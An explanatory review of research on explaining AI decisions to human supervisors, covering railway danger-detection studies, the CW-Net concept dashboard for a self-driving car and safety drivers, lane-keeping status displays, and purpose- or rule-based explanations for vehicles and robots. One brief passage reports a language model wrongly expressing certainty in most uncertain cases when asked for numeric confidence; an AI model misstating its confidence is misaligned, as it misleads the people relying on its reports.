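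Without this warning, participants did not clearly reject the defective models, whichever type of explanation they saw. The median rating was 3 with an explanation and 4 without one. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for participants who saw scores for named concepts, but stayed at 3 for those who saw the training images that had influenced the model most. Of the methods tested, showing these training images is the closest to showing the example images in the railway experiments. Müller and Klausing cite the study as evidence that concept-based explanations help people detect biases, but it supports this only for artefacts that people know about and can see.

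Example images did worse still when a model had several subtle biases. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 240 participants had to find out which features a model used to distinguish two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks. The animals differed mainly in the position of their legs relative to the spine, a relation like a person's distance from the track. Participants who saw rows of example images with highlighted regions did worse than those who saw a plain grid of pictures, sorted by how confidently the model had assigned them to one animal or the other.

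*Two4Two* (2021), an earlier study with the same kind of animals, suggests that viewers can sometimes recognise relations. Of 30 participants who saw sorted pictures, 83% correctly confirmed that the model used limb position, while only 43% found a bias towards certain colours. Limb position distinguishes the animals, so participants had good reason to check it. They had less reason to suspect colour, even though it is easier to see. A railway auditor would likewise think to check whether a model uses distance, but has little reason to suspect that it uses a shed.

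Some common tests of example images would not reveal the problem either, because similar images do well on them. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 participants picked out the image that did not belong in a set and named what the others had in common. Five pictures of people beside the red shed would easily pass such a test, since participants could spot an image from another location and name the shed as the common feature.

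### A simulated AI, lay viewers and ratings

Both railway experiments used a simulated AI. The researchers chose the example images, so they could keep a feature constant or vary it. A real system would produce messier sets. A model that relied on sunny weather or rural scenery might retrieve pictures from many different places, with no repeated background. Müller and Klausing therefore expect such reliance to be harder to notice in practice than in their experiment.

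Real example images may also misrepresent what the model did. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) argues that common tests have given high faithfulness scores to methods even though the model's output does not clearly follow from the explanations shown to users. If so, a viewer could interpret the images correctly and still be wrong about the model. Methods for explaining judgements of danger are also less developed than those for explaining object recognition. For example, the railway system described in *Interpretable Railway Object Classification Using Part-Prototype Networks* (2026) classifies objects.

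The participants were not professionals; Müller and Klausing recruited theirs from a university pool. AI specialists would probably know about shortcut learning and might look for repeated backgrounds, but neither they nor railway specialists have taken the test.

The most serious limitation is that the ratings do not show what participants noticed. A participant could have realised that the AI used the background and still given it a good rating for a correct decision. Similarly, in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. In Müller's 2025 experiment, ratings depended more on whether participants agreed with the AI than on whether the examples were precise or general. When the AI called a scene dangerous and gave precise examples, the average rating was 90.8 when participants agreed and 40.7 when they did not.

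People's opinions of an explanation can also differ from how well they use it. In the experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, participants rated the example images the least clear of all the explanations but answered most accurately with them. The least accurate group was the most confident. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) also warns against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires, after a survey on explanations of image recognition. Müller and Klausing's study would have been more informative if participants had also predicted the AI's decision for the same person in a different place.

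### Designs that might help

One option is to name the feature that the examples share. Müller suggests that a phrase such as "being on tracks" could help people recognise a generalisation, but has not tested this. Such a phrase may not change participants' ratings much, since many had already written similar labels themselves and still preferred precise examples. A label could be more useful when the shared feature is irrelevant and people overlook it, as in "all five pictures come from the same yard".

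*DEXTER* (2025) presents software that writes reports on the biases of image classifiers. In its user study, 100 online workers rated how well such reports reflected whether a model had gender bias. As in the railway experiments, they gave ratings but did not have to decide whether to use the model.

Contrasting cases would make the viewer's task easier. For the man beside the shed, the display could show the same man at the same distance from the rail in a place without the shed, then the same yard with the man ten metres away, with the model's answer for each. If the alarm stops when the shed disappears but continues when the man moves away, the viewer can see the fault without comparing five different scenes. Nobody has tested this design for railway danger. Sixt and colleagues tested a related one, in which software gradually altered a picture to change the model's answer. Participants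 did about as well with it as with the sorted grid, and identified some features more accurately.

The sorted grid would be easy to try on railway scenes. An auditor would see many pictures arranged from "certainly harmless" to "certainly dangerous" and might notice that the shed appears only at the dangerous end. The grid is also untested for judgments of danger, and it would work only if the collection included harmless scenes in the yard and dangerous ones elsewhere.

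Auditors could also receive a list of irrelevant features to check, such as location, weather, season and camera position. The results from Adebayo and colleagues suggest that such a warning can help with visible artefacts. But in their technical tests, the methods were poor at revealing a blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. A list would also leave out any feature that nobody had thought of.

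A developer can measure how much a model depends on each feature on the list, so the auditor does not have to notice a pattern. Adebayo and colleagues measured a model's dependence on an artefact by adding it to images and counting how often the answer changed to the class associated with it. Sixt and colleagues changed one feature of their animals at a time. Changing the legs' position reversed 41.7% of the model's answers, while changing the background reversed only 2.6%. A railway developer could place the same people in front of different backgrounds and report, next to the example images, the percentage of verdicts that changed. If a new background reversed 40% of the verdicts, the auditor would know that the model depended on the background without having to notice the shed.

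## Safety drivers reading a self-driving car's concepts

A developer who can change a model's design can make it assign a few named concepts to a scene and then decide using those concepts alone. People can read the names to see what the model relies on, without needing example images. An irrelevant feature such as a red shed can affect the decision only by changing one of the concepts.

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) built such a model for a real car. The team, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, showed the model's concepts to safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel during tests and take over if the car drives unsafely. When the car brakes for no visible reason, a safety driver has to work out why, because the cause affects when it will happen again. Most earlier research on explaining self-driving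 cars used surveys, simulators or a human driver pretending to be the car.

### How the car chooses a path

The software in the car has three stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the objects nearby, planning chooses a path, and control makes the car follow it. Kenny and colleagues changed only the planning stage. Their original planner was a neural network that had learned from 80 hours of expert driving to choose the path most like a human driver's. The modified version, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), works as follows:

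1. The planner generates 146 candidate paths.
2. An encoder combines each path with the description of the scene and turns the pair into a list of numbers, called an encoding.
3. A classifier turns each encoding into percentages for 8 or 10 concepts, depending on the version. They include "close to another vehicle" and "approaching stopped vehicle".
4. A new reward layer uses only these percentages to score each path.
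5. The car follows the path with the highest score, and the dashboard shows the concept percentages for that path.

In the original planner, the reward layer scored the encodings directly, and no human can read those. The new rule is:

chosen path = the path τ that maximises R′(C(E(h, τ)))

Here h is the encoded scene, E is the encoder that combines h with a path, C is the concept classifier, and R′ is the new reward layer. All input to R′ passes through C.

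The table shows how a concept can change the car's choice. All the numbers are invented, and it leaves out most of the concepts.

| Candidate path | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Stopped" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the classifier registers a stopped vehicle** | | | |
| Drive on | 80% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Brake to a halt | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| **If it does not** | | | |
| Drive on | 10% | 5% | 0.8 |
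| Brake to a halt | 10% | 90% | 0.3 |

The car brakes in the first case and drives on in the second. This difference comes entirely from the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", even though its percentage is the same for both paths in each case.

Kenny and colleagues trained the classifier and the new reward layer together and left the rest of the network unchanged. Training reduced the average of two measures of error, called losses. The concept loss is high when the classifier's percentages disagree with the labels on the training scenes. The path loss is high when the reward layer gives a low probability to the path that the original planner chose. Both are types of cross-entropy, which is especially high for confident mistakes. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1, but at 10% it is about 2.3.

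The path loss was meant to keep the car driving as before, and it did. In simulation, CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. But the original planner had clear weaknesses, avoiding collisions in only 81% of simulations when it started from a standstill. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account of the project, Tomov (2026) describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. Those gaps led to many surprising behaviors for the safety drivers to explain.

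### Three surprises on a private track

On the track, the researchers recorded what the drivers thought before and after considering the concepts. The researchers had not planned the surprises, but once one occurred, they could test the explanation by changing the scene.

The car first surprised the driver by repeatedly stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the dashboard pointed to "close to another vehicle", a label for scenes with a vehicle within three metres, and there were parked cars nearby. To test this, the driver manually moved the car further away from them and switched self-driving back on. The label's percentage fell and the car drove on.

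At another spot, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. However, the percentage for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, and its speed and the concept percentage followed almost the same course as before. The cone was not causing the stops, and a driver who knew this would expect the car to brake there even on an empty road.

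The third surprise involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, so the driver had good reason to believe that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the percentage for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Nobody changed the scene to test the explanation, but a later analysis showed that the driver's caution was justified. The perception stage had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate backup system, which brakes when a collision is imminent, had stopped the car each time.

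The physical tests are the strongest part of this evidence because the dashboard could not have confirmed the driver's initial belief in either of the first two episodes. The version of the network used there had only eight concepts: left, right, straight, stopped, slow, intersection, approaching stopped vehicle and close to another vehicle. If the passenger zone or the cone had caused the stop, the dashboard could only have shown the cause as one of these eight. For example, the classifier might have mistaken the cone for a stopped vehicle, a possibility that only removing the cone ruled out.

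The test with the parked cars is less conclusive because moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else, including the passenger zone. However, Kenny and colleagues found that the percentage for "close to another vehicle" predicted when the car would stop and start in this episode.

The three episodes also do not show how often the concepts would mislead a driver. In a preprint of the same work, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) describe them as notable situations in which the explanations helped. They also mention a fourth, left out of the main account, in which the displayed concept was not the cause. A fair estimate would require counting all the surprises on the track, including those where the concepts were misleading or did not help.

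### Showing what the planner missed

The cyclist episode is the most important for safety because the car's behaviour gave no sign of a problem. A driver who judged only by results would have grown more confident with each safe stop, even though only the car's last safeguard was working. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* notes that a driver who knew this could slow down or take over sooner, and that engineers could fix the planner.

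However, a low percentage is easy to overlook. A driver has to see the cyclist, look for the matching concept and realise that its percentage should be high. This driver noticed only over several tests, on a closed track with a researcher and an engineer in the car.

A low percentage can also have more than one cause. The planner may be ignoring cyclists, or the classifier may be bad at recognising the concept while the car responds to cyclists in another way, such as through "slow" and "stopped". In tests on stored data, the classifier's score for the cyclist concept was close to zero, so the percentage would probably have been low near any cyclist. According to the preprint, the training data might have contained too few cyclists, or the training method might not have compensated for their rarity. According to the journal version, the planner received no input about cyclists. The researchers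 had to look inside the system to find the cause because the dashboard showed only that something was wrong.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct way to show what a car has missed. In a driving simulator, 48 drivers supervised a car that failed to respond to six hazards and gave no warning. One group saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around everything the car had supposedly detected, so the car had missed any pedestrian without a box. A second group saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

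The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved drivers' takeovers by increasing their awareness. However, drivers rated their own awareness, which is a weaker measure than a test of what they knew. Still, a missing box has an advantage over a low percentage because drivers are already looking where the box should be.

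A missing box helps only if the driver has seen the hazard. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, the driver sees no pedestrian and no box, just as on an empty road.

The car on the track could have given a stronger warning because its perception stage had detected the cyclist. Software could compare the objects perception finds with those the planner receives and display "cyclist detected, but not used in planning". Nobody has tested such a message on safety drivers. The warning would fail if perception had missed the cyclist, because there would be no mismatch to report.

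Ordinary cars show how much a status display depends on the system detecting its own failures. Many cars with lane keeping assist have a dashboard symbol showing whether the system detects the lane markings. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared this status with a separate camera system and with the driver's steering over about 11 hours of real driving in 13 car models. They estimate that the cars reported "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. In half of the periods when the separate system had low confidence, the status stayed "detected" throughout.

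During these silent periods, when the status read "detected" but the separate system had low confidence and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed. A driver who learns to trust such a symbol will be most relaxed when it is wrong. The 47% is an estimate from a statistical model, since nobody can directly record what a manufacturer's software perceives.

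### Follow-up studies with video

Kenny and colleagues then tested whether other people would learn the same things from the concepts as the safety drivers had. Nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched videos of the three track episodes. They chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if the scene were different, and said how confident they were. They then watched the same videos with the concepts displayed and answered again.

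Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts improved at identifying the reason. Those whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions. Improving could mean changing from a wrong answer to the right one, becoming more confident in a right answer, or becoming less confident in a wrong one.

This study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the video twice. The question also required little understanding, because participants had to choose between the passenger zone and the parked cars, and the screen read "close to another vehicle". Their predictions are more informative because they had to apply the reason to a new scene.

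The preprint reports an earlier online study that did have a control group. All 120 participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. The average was 3.37 for those who had seen the concepts and 5.46 for those who had seen a generic explanation. Seeing the concepts clearly made people doubt the mistaken belief, but that is easier than working out the correct explanation.

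For the largest study in the journal version, the team recorded the concepts on public roads in Las Vegas. They selected 12 clips. In half of them the car did something surprising, such as stopping unnecessarily, and the other half were unsurprising. After attention checks, 99 of the 100 participants remained. Of these, 51 saw the concepts and 48 saw the car's speed and steering, so that both groups had something to read.

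The researchers used SAGAT, which stops a scenario and questions people about it. After each clip, the screen went black and participants answered six questions, each with two possible answers. Four tested perception (for example, what information the car had), one tested comprehension (why the car was acting as it was), and one tested projection (what it would do if something changed).

The table gives the differences between the groups as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Positive values mean the group with the concepts did better.

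| Questions | Surprising events (95% confidence interval) | Unsurprising events |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 (0.86 to 1.72) | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.41) | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 (0.20 to 1.01) | −0.14 |

In surprising events, the benefit was large for perception and comprehension and medium for projection. If scores followed a normal distribution, the average participant with the concepts would have scored higher than about 90% of the control group on perception and about 73% on projection.

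The perception result is the least impressive of the three, because the display may have contained some of the answers. Someone who has just seen a high percentage for "pedestrian" can report that the car registered a pedestrian, while someone who has seen only speed and steering has to guess. A display can legitimately give people information they could not otherwise get, but the result mostly shows that they could read and remember it. The benefit was smallest for projection, which matters most to a safety driver.

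Kenny and colleagues conclude that the concepts did no harm in unsurprising events, since none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But comprehension was lower with the concepts, by a medium-sized amount (d = −0.51). With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to −0.1, and the difference would have been significant without the correction (p of about 0.01). The concepts may therefore have made ordinary driving harder to understand, perhaps because people looked for a special reason when there was none. Safety drivers spend most of a shift watching ordinary driving, so researchers should check this in a larger study.

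Another weakness of the clips is that, for safety reasons, a human drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers chose moments when the human's driving matched the planner's on the track. When the car stopped in a clip, it was because a person had pressed the brake. The correct answer to "Why is the car doing that?" therefore could not be the real reason for the stop. It presumably depended on what the concepts indicated, which favoured the participants who could see them.

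The researchers reply in part that the concept percentages were distributed similarly on the track and on public roads, although the team collected the two datasets more than a year apart, with different cars and software. This suggests that the network behaves consistently in busier surroundings. But the clips resembled failures the team already knew about, and participants only answered questions. It remains unknown whether safety drivers who see the concepts take over sooner, or whether reading them takes too much attention off the road.

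### Labels that are often wrong

CW-Net's labels were wrong more often than the successful episodes suggest. On stored driving data, the classifier's average precision was 23% and its average recall was 77%. At those rates, if a concept applied to 100 scenes, the classifier would find 77 of them and wrongly assign the concept to about 258 others.

The concepts in the track episodes did even worse. According to the preprint, precision was 10% for "close to another vehicle", 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and zero for "close to cyclist". These figures are hard to reconcile with the MIT News statement that the large training dataset enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately.

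Kenny and colleagues reply that they expect more sophisticated, better-trained planners to separate concepts more clearly, so companies' best models should have less of a problem. They also argue that a concept the network cannot recognise is often particularly useful, because it may show why the car fails. For instance, if the network cannot distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, that could explain why the car drives on when it should stop.

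The second reply is convincing for engineers, who can compare a concept with the correct labels over thousands of scenes, but less so for a safety driver, who sees one percentage at a time. When "approaching stopped vehicle" appears on an empty road, the driver can recognise the mistake and expect the car to brake. But in heavy traffic a vehicle is nearly always close by, so a label assigned too freely will look right even when it has little to do with what the car does next.

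Low precision also complicates the claim that the explanations are faithful. The researchers call them causally faithful because the reward layer receives only the percentages, which therefore determine the path. Yet CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner, even though many of its labels are wrong. The percentages therefore probably carry information that their labels do not describe. For example, a change from 58% to 62% for "approaching stopped vehicle" might reflect the curve of the road. Researchers who study concept-based networks call this leakage. Where it occurs, the percentage is part of the cause of the decision, but its label describes that cause poorly.

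The dashboard also does not show how much each concept contributed to the decision. In the invented example above, "stopped" had the highest percentage for the chosen path, but it only described the path. The car chose that path because of "approaching stopped vehicle". According to the preprint, the network was biased towards "stopped" and "close to another vehicle", so a driver who always took the highest percentage as the reason would often be wrong. The software could identify the decisive concept by changing one percentage at a time and checking whether the car would choose a different path, and the display could then highlight that concept.

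In the episode with the parked cars, the team used a different version, in which the classifier ran alongside the original reward layer. The car's decision did not depend on the concepts, so the explanation lacked even the basic guarantee of faithfulness. The researchers acknowledge that this version may be less faithful, but consider it simpler to add to an existing planner and cite evidence that explanations of this kind are often useful. The driver's test supports them in this case, since the car did start moving when the percentage fell. Without such a test, a driver could not know whether the label described the planner's reasons or just the surroundings.

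Finally, according to the preprint, CW-Net can attribute a stop to the scene's similarity to training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but cannot explain why it rates them as similar. After the cone had gone, nobody could tell from the dashboard what the network was mistaking for a vehicle. Example images might help the driver or an engineer work this out, if they could study them after the test.

### Percentages on the dashboard

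Kenny and colleagues displayed the concepts as percentages to make them easier to interpret. They cite a 1995 paper in support, but in it the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people reason better about probabilities shown as counts, such as "8 out of 10", than as percentages. None of the CW-Net studies compared percentages with counts, words or symbols.

A driver could easily misread these percentages because the threshold for counting a concept as active varies. In the Las Vegas study, the researchers counted "close to another vehicle" as active only above 94%, a threshold they had derived from the track tests, while the threshold for "approaching stopped vehicle" was 50%. Most people would take a 90% reading for the first concept to mean that the car was almost certainly reacting to a nearby vehicle, but the researchers counted the concept as inactive at that level. A 60%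 reading for the second concept looks much weaker, but it counted as active.

The percentages also differed in type. In the version with eight concepts, a high percentage for left, right or straight meant low percentages for the other two. The percentages for concepts such as "intersection" were independent and could all be high at once. A plain list of percentages would not show a driver this difference.

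Numbers can also impress people who do not understand them. In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots moved identically and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in everyday language, another announced each move, and the third displayed five unlabelled numbers with many decimal places. The participants did not know that these numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible action was.

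Participants ranked the robots on qualities such as how intelligent they were and how easy they were to understand. Overall, both the AI students and the people without AI knowledge preferred the robot that gave reasons. The AI students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they found it harder to understand. The people without AI knowledge preferred the robot that announced its moves to the one with the numbers in most respects, but did not consider it more intelligent.

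The written comments help explain this. Many students assumed that numbers were a sign of a sound method and that, given time, they could use them to find faults. But the numbers could show only which action the robot preferred, not why. Some people without AI knowledge also thought well of the robot, but because they could not understand its numbers. One of them "deemed it to be intelligent" for that reason.

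The experiment is limited evidence about dashboards, because a percentage beside a named concept is much easier to understand than five unlabelled decimals, and participants did not have to rely on the decimals to rank the robots. The students' reaction is still relevant, because test engineers and experienced safety drivers are also used to technical displays. They may be the people most inclined to read too much into a percentage.

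Studies of other AI systems suggest that numbers change people's confidence more readily than they improve judgement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted advice more often when the AI displayed high confidence, but their decisions did not improve because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, whichever explanation they saw.

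Adding detail about uncertainty does not necessarily make people more sceptical. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants' average confidence in an AI's answers was 3.24 out of 5 in the baseline condition and highest, at 3.52, in a condition that showed uncertainty at a finer level.

Replacing numbers with words would not be enough to solve the problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes an experiment in which hedged answers, such as those starting with "I'm not sure", made people accept less of an AI's advice without improving their accuracy. Naval officers preferred words to numbers for threat ratings, but that does not show that words led to better decisions. Cars could also show uncertainty with a symbol. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites an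 earlier study in which a simple, human-like symbol for uncertainty increased both awareness of the situation and trust, though more trust helps only if the car is reliable.

The source of a number matters as well as its format. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that a language model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to rate its confidence as a number, compared with 14% when it used words. CW-Net calculates its percentages differently, so this result does not directly apply to it. But designers should check that a number is reliable before displaying it. For CW-Net, that would mean checking how often there is a stopped vehicle ahead when the display reads 80%.

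Safety drivers may not need exact percentages while the car is moving. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their windscreen display to avoid overloading drivers, though they did not test a version with scores. A dashboard for CW-Net could show only the concepts above their thresholds, such as "reacting to: stopped vehicle", and keep the percentages in a log for engineers. It would need an exception for missing concepts, because the cyclist reading that made the driver slow down was below its threshold and would have been hidden. Researchers could compare this design with one that shows percentages by giving safety drivers clips, some with wrong labels, and measuring whether they notice the errors and how soon they take over.

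## Explaining a machine's action by its purpose or its safety rule

CW-Net's dashboard showed safety drivers what the planner had registered, such as a stopped vehicle, but not the purpose of the car's actions. Suppose a self-driving car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a ball rolls into the road from behind a truck. The car brakes hard, and the person supervising it, who has not seen the ball, wants to know why. The table gives four possible answers, whose wording and distances are invented.

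| Kind of explanation | Answer | What the supervisor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | "A ball rolled into the lane." | Look for the ball |
| Purpose | "To avoid hitting anyone who runs after the ball." | Expect caution at other signs of a hidden person |
| Counterfactual | "Without the ball, the car would have driven on." | Learn what would have changed the action |
| Safety rule | "Object at 10 metres, minimum distance 15." | Work out when the car can move again |

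The scene comes from *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025), which also distinguishes the first three kinds of explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues point out why a purpose can be so useful for prediction. Somebody who intends to drive home will still get there by another road if the usual one is closed. Likewise, a supervisor who knows a machine's purpose can predict what it will do in circumstances the explanation does not cover, provided that the machine really has that purpose.

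### How people explain self-driving cars

Gyevnar and colleagues ran two online studies in the United States. In the first, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short overhead animations of a blue car merging, giving way or braking. They knew the car's destination. For each animation, they described what the car did and then answered three questions: why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose), how the scene influenced it (mechanism), and what changes would have made it act differently (counterfactual). Half the participants read that the car was self-driving, and half read only that it was a car.

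The writers often mentioned purposes without being asked to, much as train drivers attribute intentions to people near the tracks. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to".

In the second study, 382 other people each watched one animation and rated 13 of the explanations written for it. They rated how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, with other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated how satisfying, complete and detailed it was, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a quality score. Participants separately rated whether the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

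Answers to the purpose and mechanism questions scored slightly higher for quality than answers to the counterfactual question (by 0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model). Scores varied far more among answers to the same question than between questions. For a scene in which the car stopped for pedestrians, one answer to the purpose question said that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, and it scored 4.8 out of 5. Another answer, "It just followed the directions", scored 2.06.

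A second analysis provides better evidence for explaining actions by their purpose. Readers gave higher ratings to explanations they thought dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever question the writer had answered. This feature predicted ratings of quality and trust better than any other the researchers measured. However, the same readers also judged how far each explanation dealt with goals, and those who liked an explanation may have overestimated this.

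The ratings did not differ by whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or just a car. This suggests that people explain both in much the same way. It is weaker evidence about whether readers accept a purpose as an explanation as readily for a machine as for a human driver, because everyone in the second study was asked about a "self-driving car".

The low scores for counterfactuals may not apply to every machine either. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which people preferred counterfactual explanations of software that judged whether somebody was over the alcohol limit for driving. That software applied a simple rule, as many safety controllers do. The wording also matters, because "if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" gives no purpose, whereas "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit them" implies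 one. The counterfactual question called for the first type.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, found similar preferences in a study of a kitchen-cleaning robot. People wanted explanations when the robot surprised them, and preferred short ones that stated the intention behind the confusing action. Neither result shows that stating a purpose improves judgement. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether their readers could predict the car's behaviour. Their writers were also explaining animations, not the decisions of a particular AI model, so the ratings show which explanations people like but not whether those explanations are true.

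### Inferring a purpose from recorded driving

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a short paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, asks why a car stopped when another vehicle cut into its lane. The paper summarises a method for inferring purposes from behaviour, and Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, describe its use on real driving data:

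1. Software describes each moment by eleven features, such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian is ahead, and labels the car's action, for example "brake".
2. It counts how often each action followed each situation, and what situation came next.
3. The researchers write a list of possible desires. Each one pairs certain situations with suitable actions. For letting a pedestrian cross, the situation is a pedestrian and a crosswalk ahead, and the suitable actions are braking and stopping.
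4. For each situation, the software adds up the probabilities of every sequence of events that ends with the car fulfilling the desire. The total is the car's "intention".
5. If the total reaches a threshold, here 0.5, the software attributes the intention to the car.

In an invented example, the car has a pedestrian and a crosswalk ahead. In the recordings, it braked at once in 60% of such moments. In another 30%, it first drove a little closer, then braked in half of those cases. In the remaining 10%, it drove past. The intention to let the pedestrian cross is therefore 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is above the threshold.

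An "intention" in this sense is a forecast based on the car's past behaviour. The method needs no access to the planner, so it works with any car, but it cannot distinguish a goal from a habit. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which introduced the method, lets the user set the threshold for attributing an intention. A higher threshold makes the attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

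Montese and colleagues applied the method to 830 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. They could attribute at least one intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and the probability that it would then fulfil the desire was 92.0%. They calculated both figures from the graph, so the second measures how consistent the recorded driving was, not how well the method predicts new drives. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk appeared only 1.0% of the time and was fulfilled with a probability of 83.6%. They did not run a user study.

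The method failed in the scene that a supervisor would most want explained. The car was finishing a lane change to the left when another vehicle cut in without signalling, and the car braked almost to a standstill. The method's explanation was that the car braked to further a lane change to the left, but the support for this was only a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues think the car was probably braking for a purpose missing from their list, such as avoiding an obstacle.

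Montese's 2026 paper uses the same scene to illustrate a better answer, that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. The car is the same in both answers, and the stated purpose differs only because the list of possible purposes changed.

The 2026 paper also proposes a way to separate what a car is pursuing from what its surroundings allow. Besides the car's intention, the software would calculate the highest value that intention could reach if the car chose every action to fulfil that desire. In another invented example, a car has an intention of 0.3 to let a cyclist merge. If the highest possible value is also 0.3, the car is doing all it can, but if it is 0.9, the car is mostly pursuing something else. Montese also wants to explain how a car ranks several purposes, for example that it intended both to change lane and to stay safe, and put safety first when the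 other vehicle appeared. This work is still in progress, and the paper reports no new evaluation.

### Overall goals and immediate movements

An explanation of a machine's purpose can be correct but too general or too detailed to help. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) propose in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that a machine's intentions be displayed at one of three levels, depending on what the person needs. A distal intention is the overall goal, such as taking the passengers to the station. A proximal intention applies that goal to the current situation, such as letting the cyclist go first. A motor intention specifies the movement, such as braking to a halt before the line. The researchers also propose showing how confident the system is that the action will achieve its goal.

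The main aim of this approach is to restore operators' sense of control, which tends to weaken when a machine makes the decisions. In an earlier study, a system displayed the word "AVOID" and an arrow before it changed direction. Such messages increased people's sense of control, and displaying proximal intentions increased it more than displaying motor intentions alone. In 2022, the effect of displaying the most abstract level of intention was still untested.

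Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian then tested all three levels together in *Trusting Artificial Agents* (2023). Sixty people played a cooking game with an artificial partner, and half of them could see its intentions. These players trusted the partner more than the other players did and thought it contributed more to the team. But their teams did not score higher, and they pressed fewer keys. Across the experiment, players who rated the partner's contribution highly tended to have lower scores.

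A player who leaves more work to a partner in a game loses a few points at most, but a safety driver who does the same may stop checking the road. The study did not test how players responded when the displayed intentions were wrong, so it cannot show whether the extra trust would have lasted after a mistake.

The middle level seems the most promising for somebody who may have to take over. "Let the cyclist go first" is specific enough that the supervisor can see when it is wrong, for instance if there is no cyclist or the car is speeding up. "Take the passengers to the station" fits almost anything the car does, so it cannot reveal a mistake, and "Brake before the line" mostly repeats what the supervisor will soon feel.

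### Reading the reason from the safety rule

A robot that works beside people often stops because a fixed safety limit overrides its task. Its software can then report the limit without inferring a purpose. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, propose such a system for construction sites. At each moment, the robot records the state of the worker, the robot and the surroundings, the safety limits in force, any limits that the situation violates, and the action it selects. It answers three types of question from this record:

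- For "Why did you stop?", it looks up the violated limit, for example that a worker came closer than 1.5 metres.
- For "Why didn't you continue?", it checks which limit the alternative action would violate.
- For "What if I step back?", it changes the worker's position in a copy of the record and applies the same limits again.

A worker can learn from the last answer what would let the robot continue, but can never use it to relax a limit, such as the minimum distance.

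In the paper's example, a robot carrying a steel beam pauses when a forklift blocks its view. When a worker asks why, the robot replies that its visibility confidence fell below the required threshold because something was blocking its view of Zone C. The worker asks whether it was the forklift near the column, and the robot confirms this. He then asks what would happen if he guided the robot past by hand. The robot answers that it can switch to a following mode if he stays within one metre of its right side. He agrees, and the robot switches modes.

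The worker learns more from an explanation that states what is blocking the robot and what he can do about it than from a light that means "safety stop". The message "I stopped to keep you safe" would have been easier to understand, but it would have left out both facts.

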